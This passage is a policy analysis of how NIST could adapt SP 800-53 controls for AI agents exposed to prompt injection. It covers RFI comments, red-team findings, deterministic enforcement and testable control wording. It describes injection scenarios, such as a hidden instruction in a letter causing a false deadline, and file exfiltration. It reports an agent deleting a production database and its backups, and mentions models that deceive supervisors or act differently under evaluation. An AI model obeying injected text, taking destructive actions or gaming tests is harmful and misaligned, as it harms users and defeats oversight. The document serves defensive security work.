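In September 2025, the Department of War (2025), as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced a new process for managing cybersecurity risk that emphasizes continuous monitoring. In July 2026, the library page of its chief information officer (DoD CIO) still listed the AI guide, which lets an authorizing official accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system at all in certain cases, with a written justification and a formal exception to policy. If an official did this for an agent that reads text from outsiders, the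 official would probably learn of a successful injection from the people it harmed.

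## Can tailoring controls address a weakness with no complete fix?

Tailored controls can limit what a successful prompt injection does, but they can't stop a model from following injected text. How useful they are depends largely on whether NIST writes those limits as requirements that an assessor can test. Many of the organizations that commented on agent security in 2026 wanted NIST to build on its existing catalogue, but they disagreed about what it should add and whether compliance should be mandatory.

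### What commenters asked NIST to do

In January 2026, NIST's AI center, CAISI, asked the public how to secure agents, including where existing cybersecurity approaches hold promise and where they may have gaps. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Lam (2026) counted over 80 substantive comments among the more than 500 responses.

In May, NIST published its own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. The summary describes the commenters' views and doesn't commit NIST to any control. The commenters chose to take part, so their agreement is weak evidence of what security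 specialists in general think.

When NIST launched the overlay project, it said it expected the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software. The most common position in the filings is close to this. According to Wallsten and Lam, Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and several trade associations wanted NIST to add material on agents to SP 800-53 and its other frameworks rather than create a separate set of rules.

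Some evidence from practice supports tailoring existing controls. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes what the company's red team found in six months of attacking agents. Four failures kept recurring: no control over who could use the agent, tools that could run any code, unrestricted outgoing network traffic, and passwords or keys stored in readable text. The first was the most common. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorized user of the internal network. These problems aren't new, and the catalogue already has controls for them. An overlay that only got organizations to apply those controls to their agents would remove much of what the testers exploited.

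Other commenters thought this would leave too much uncovered. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agrees in its *Agent Security RFI* that many of the questions are old. But ordinary software carries out instructions that someone wrote in advance, while an agent interprets its input and chooses what to do, so an organization also has to trust the agent's judgment.

Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, filed for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI. He finds the catalogue's principles applicable but identifies three gaps in SP 800-53 and related frameworks:

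- They assume that a system has a fixed attack surface and that its outputs follow predictably from its inputs.
- They don't settle whose authority prevails when a user, a developer, a platform and several agents give conflicting instructions.
- They don't address failures that arise from the interaction of agents that each comply with the rules.

The first gap is partly debatable, because the catalogue also governs human staff, whose behavior nobody can fully predict. But desktop security relies on the assumptions that most users act in good faith, that fear of getting caught deters many of the others, and that people work slowly, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a version of the filing by the AI search company Perplexity. A caseworker who wanted to steal 40,000 files would need time and might lose her job. A hijacked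 assistant could take them in minutes, and the threat of punishment wouldn't deter it.

### Enforcement outside the model

Li and colleagues conclude that an agent system needs at least one deterministic layer, meaning ordinary code that blocks prohibited actions whatever the model produces. Their examples include lists of permitted tools, limits on how often an agent can move money or delete files, and checks on the values it passes to a tool. Wallsten and Lam found the same argument in filings from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for leading AI developers) and the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike. Mallah would make such controls the primary defence and use one model to supervise another only as a supplement, because an agent that can deceive people might also deceive its supervisor.

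Li and colleagues don't want to rely on better filters, partly because of the base-rate problem. Suppose the benefits agency receives 30,000 messages, ten of which contain an injection. A filter that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would flag nine injections and about 300 harmless messages. If the agency discarded every flagged message, it would ignore about 300 honest people. A rule against writing to unlisted addresses avoids this problem.

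The filings differ on how widely organizations already use such controls. Li and colleagues describe human confirmation and lists of permitted tools as widely deployed and the most mature kind of protection. Mallah calls narrow permissions and audit logs mature in concept but "severely underimplemented" for agents. These measures differ somewhat, but NVIDIA's findings fit Mallah's account better.

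NIST has moved towards this position in two documents outside the overlay project, neither of which sets a requirement. In its August post on agent identity, NIST wrote that "model-only" guardrails are "not yet fully equipped" to solve agents' security problems. Its October design tenets call for deterministic software to make access decisions.

Vassilev (2025), one of the NIST staff members who presented the overlay project, argues that no robust set of guardrails exists against adversarial prompts. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, he bases this on an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. In the form he uses, the theorem shows that any checking procedure misses some truth. This is a researcher's argument and not NIST policy, which is only that such guardrails are insufficient on their own.

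Even if the proof holds, an overlay could still do a lot to reduce the risk. The proof would show that some prompt can defeat a guardrail, but not how hard that prompt is to find, and an attacker who needs a million attempts is a smaller threat than one who needs ten. The argument also seems to concern guardrails that have to judge prompts or behavior, which software that checks a recipient against an approved list doesn't have to do.

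People who call an outside layer "necessary" may mean that a sound design needs one or that the government should require one. Li and colleagues ask NIST for a reference design that engineers and auditors can use as a checklist. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026), a filing by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, proposes that NIST set minimum engineering requirements for agents' authority and use of tools, and that federal procurement rules make compliance mandatory.

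Many trade associations instead want voluntary, non-prescriptive guidance. Two of them, USTelecom and the Information Technology Industry Council, are also among those asking NIST to add material on agents to its existing frameworks. Asking for overlays therefore does not mean asking for binding requirements.

### Withholding combinations of access

A third group would deny agents certain combinations of access altogether. In September 2026 guidance that Help Net Security describes, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, advise against giving any single component all three capabilities in Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

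Siskind and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by starting from the harm. They recommend a method from Idaho National Laboratory in which engineers list the outcomes they can't permit, trace every path to each outcome, and then redesign the system to close those paths. In their view, most agent failures are "authority failures", in which an agent had permission to do something it should never have been able to do.

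IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* gives an example from May 2026. An agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. The incident did not involve prompt injection, but an attacker who hijacked the agent would have had the same power.

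This approach is easy to check, but it rules out some useful systems. A strict ban would have ruled out the original version of the benefits assistant. Siskind and colleagues accept that their method works best for clearly defined scenarios, and they would pair it with monitoring and human oversight to address unforeseen dangers.

A ban on combinations could fit within NIST's existing catalogue. Under AC-5, separation of duties, an organization identifies duties that different people must perform and sets access rights to match. For instance, an agency might stop the person who approves a payment from also issuing it. An overlay could extend AC-5 to agents, though NIST hasn't proposed doing so.

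### Advice that nobody has to follow

In the sample entries for predictive AI, NIST put almost all of its tailoring into discussion text, which sets no requirements. If it does the same for agents, an organization could ignore every sentence about prompt injection and still meet the controls. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, a 2025 NIST notice, describes overlays as "fully-specified" sets of controls, enhancements and guidance. Leaving a control's most important blank empty would fit poorly with that description.

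Wallsten and Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard, even a purely voluntary one, as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases. They also expect procurement officials and insurers to adopt it. A company might then have little practical choice about following it.

This prediction holds better for precise text than for vague text, because an insurer can check whether a customer's agent writes only to listed recipients but would struggle to check whether the customer had adequately "considered" the risk. Pressure from insurers would also change little for the benefits agency, because its assessor would still work from the control's requirements.

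There is also a case for keeping some of the text advisory. Wallsten and Lam note that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms, and that a standard built around one technical design favors companies that already sell it. They found that only one filer, the App Association, directly raised the effect on small developers. They don't think capture by one company is currently a major concern, because the filers work on many different parts of agent systems. But if NIST chose one design for agent identity, for example, every other company would have to build around it.

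NIST can reduce this problem by requiring a result and letting companies choose the design. To keep an agent from writing to strangers, a company could use CaMeL, FIDES or a 50-line program that looks up an address.

### Passing an assessment while attacks succeed

Suppose the agency names incoming email as an input to validate under SI-10 and installs a filter. The assessor confirms that the filter checks every message and rejects malformed ones, so the agency meets the control. The next day, an injection in a well-formed email gets through. The assessor made no mistake, because SI-10 requires valid input and the message was valid.

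Siskind and colleagues would address this by changing how agents are assessed. They want NIST to add procedures for agents to SP 800-53A, its guide for assessors. They also want federal penetration tests to cover prompt injection, tool misuse, poisoned memory and attacks that move from one agent to another. Agencies would run these tests before first authorizing an agent and again after significant changes to its model or configuration.

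Assessors would still need an agreed way to measure the results. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) asks CAISI to develop rigorous evaluation frameworks, because improving resistance to prompt injection will require repeatable ways to measure it. Without repeatable measurements, two competent assessors could test the same assistant and report very different success rates.

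Mallah adds conditions for a valid test. Testers should try injections through every source the agent will read, with all its real tools connected. For the benefits assistant, those sources are claimants' questions, landlords' letters, employers' statements and old case notes. He also wants assessors to have no commercial interest in the system, and tests to allow for models that recognize an evaluation and behave differently during it.

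Defenders of tailoring reply that NIST's framework is meant to manage risk rather than eliminate it. People buy safes, for example, even though a burglar with enough time can open any of them. But testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they withstand an attack with tools, so the owner knows how quickly a guard has to arrive. An official who learns only that the agency's filter "meets SI-10" has no equivalent figure. The defenders' reply is much stronger when the assessment also includes the results of attacks on the assistant, or a list of harmful actions that the surrounding software blocks.

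### Overlays that arrive after the agents

In March 2026, Siskind and colleagues complained that the agent overlays were still in development while federal agencies were already deploying agents. They asked NIST to put those overlays first and to publish interim guidance on compensating controls for agencies that couldn't wait. Almost nine months later, NIST's project page still listed no draft, and NIST was aiming to finish the series in 2027.

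The benefits agency in this example is invented, but FedScoop reports that the Social Security Administration has asked companies for advice on an AI strategy that includes agents. David Soto, chief information security officer at the security company Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting". He wanted the government to revise its existing rules to explain what they mean for an agent.

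IT Brew also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident related to agents. The figure doesn't show how many of those incidents involved prompt injection.

Agencies could write their own rules for AI agents now, without an overlay. The catalogue already applies to agencies, and the rules would fall under AC-3, AC-4 and AC-6, which are in the moderate baseline. The FedScoop opinion piece argues that federal "zero-trust" programs, which check each request for access instead of trusting whatever is inside the network, already supply much of what agencies need.

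But each agency would then have to work out the same answers separately, and overlays exist to prevent that duplication. A large agency may have specialists who can turn AC-4 into a rule for tool calls, while a small one may have a single security officer who knows little about prompt injection. CNAS warns that without mature frameworks, the adoption of agents will either stall through excessive caution or continue unchecked until there is a serious breach.

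Moving slowly has some advantages for NIST, since an overlay finished in early 2025 might have recommended defences that Nasr and colleagues broke later that year. That is a good reason to wait before requiring any particular research design, but not before recommending lists of permitted tools, which Li and colleagues consider mature. NIST can also publish specific interim advice without finishing an overlay, as it did in its October 2026 incident practices, which are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents. According to National Law Review, the practices recommend single-use infrastructure and strict lists of permitted network destinations.

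### When every attack has a control beside it

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) assigns SP 800-53 controls to 15 threats in a table. For prompt injection, it lists SI-10, AC-6 and AC-3 as examples and leaves the final choice to a risk assessment. A reader who finds several controls for prompt injection in an overlay might assume that together they cover it.

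The landlord's letter, with its hidden instruction to report a false appeal deadline, shows what those three controls miss.

- SI-10 accepts the letter, because it is ordinary text in a permitted format.
- AC-3 allows the assistant to open the claimant's files and send a reply, because the agency has approved both.
- AC-6 changes nothing, because the assistant already has only the access that it needs for this question.

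The claimant still receives a false deadline even though all three controls work correctly. The table also lists AC-4 for model theft and for attacks that reconstruct training data, but not for prompt injection. An agency that used only the examples listed for prompt injection would miss AC-4, which could stop its assistant from sending files to a stranger.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) identifies missing protections more directly, though in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and in international standards, which are less detailed than the control catalogue. It lists five:

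| Missing protection | Closest match in SP 800-53 |
|---|---|
| Checking what an input means | None that covers ordinary prose; SI-10 checks format and permitted values |
| Separating prompts from execution | SI-10(6), which works only when the receiving program can keep data and commands apart |
| Controlling how a model's output becomes an action | AC-3 and AC-4, if an organization applies them to tool calls |
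| Governing how much an agent may do alone | AC-6, in part |
| Monitoring after deployment | CA-7 |

The matches in the second column are inferences. The first two protections, which would address prompt injection at its source, have the weakest matches. NIST could write new controls for them, but nobody yet knows how to meet such controls reliably with current models. The catalogue has usable controls for the other three protections, but they need adapting.

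Siskind and colleagues also see gaps in the control families for access, identity, audit and supply chains. For example, the audit controls rely on an organization being able to trace each action to a particular actor, which becomes difficult when agents create other agents.

NIST's method can in principle answer this criticism, because it ends with a search for gaps, and NIST has invited suggestions for controls that the catalogue lacks. But the search helps only if NIST reports what it finds. An overlay entry could include a field stating which effects of an attack the control does not address. For AC-4, the field might read, "Does not prevent false statements to permitted recipients." A reader who looked up prompt injection would then see the remaining risk next to the controls.

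The strongest reply is that some controls limit the harm even when no one detects the attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six ways to build agents that do this. In one of the simplest, the model turns a request into an action from a fixed list and never sees the result, so text in the result can't influence it. In another, the agent plans before it reads anything from outside, as CaMeL does. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry then can't add a step to the plan, but it can still change the body of an email, which is the same gap the landlord exploited.

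### Two versions of one control

AC-4 illustrates the difference between advisory and testable wording. The control has a blank for an organization's rules on where information may go. The two invented examples below show how NIST could adapt the control for agents.

The advisory version leaves the blank empty and adds this to the discussion:

> Agents may follow instructions hidden in the content they read. Organizations should consider limiting where agents can send information.

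The testable version fills in the blank:

> An agent that reads content from outside the organization may send information only to recipients the organization named before the agent read that content. Software outside the model blocks sending to any other recipient.

The benefits agency would tailor the second version by naming the recipient as the address on file for the claimant whose case is open.

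Under the advisory version, an assessor checks that the system enforces the agency's own flow rules. If those rules cover only network connections and the firewall enforces them, the agency meets the control. A good assessor might notice that the assistant can email anyone and mention it in the report, but couldn't fail the agency for ignoring the discussion text.

Under the testable version, the assessor lists every tool that can send information, then replaces the model with a simple program that tries to send forbidden messages through each one. If any of these messages is delivered, the agency doesn't meet the control. The table shows what the assessor could conclude in five situations.

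| What the assessor finds | Advisory version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| The firewall enforces the agency's network rules, but the assistant can email anyone | Met | Not met |
| A filter stopped 990 of 1,000 test injections, but the assistant can email anyone | Met | Not met |
| Replies go only to the address on file, but the assistant can send calendar invitations to anyone | Met | Not met |
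| Every tool refuses recipients who aren't on the list | Met | Met |
| Every tool refuses unlisted recipients, but an injected letter leads to a false reply to the claimant | Met | Met |

The advisory column never changes, so the authorizing official can't learn from it whether a hijacked assistant could send files to a stranger. The testable version separates the first three situations from the fourth, and its result doesn't depend on the testers' skill at deceiving a model.

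Until testers have the repeatable methods that the Frontier Model Forum wants, a limit on an agent's actions is a better basis for passing or failing a system than a limit on how often injections succeed. An assessor could test either. But if NIST required that fewer than 1% of injections succeed, an agency could pass a test made up of old attacks and then lose its files to a new one.

The stricter wording would also block some legitimate work. An office assistant couldn't carry out a request to "write to everyone mentioned in this report", because it learns the recipients from the report. The overlay could allow an exception if the user approves the list of names, but each exception is another rule to maintain. Li and colleagues warn that fine-grained permissions seem safer in theory but are hard to specify, check and maintain across a large organization. With 20 agents, ten tools and 15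 kinds of data, an agency would have 3,000 combinations to decide on. The researchers suggest starting with role-based access, which assigns permissions to jobs rather than individuals. Grouping the 20 agents into four roles would reduce the number of combinations to 600.

The last row of the table is harder to change. If NIST required software to fill in every appeal deadline, an assessor could test the requirement by having the substitute program supply a wrong date. But the model could still write "it is too late to appeal" in its own words. A requirement that every reply be accurate would cover that sentence, but an assessor could check compliance only by reading replies and comparing them with the files.
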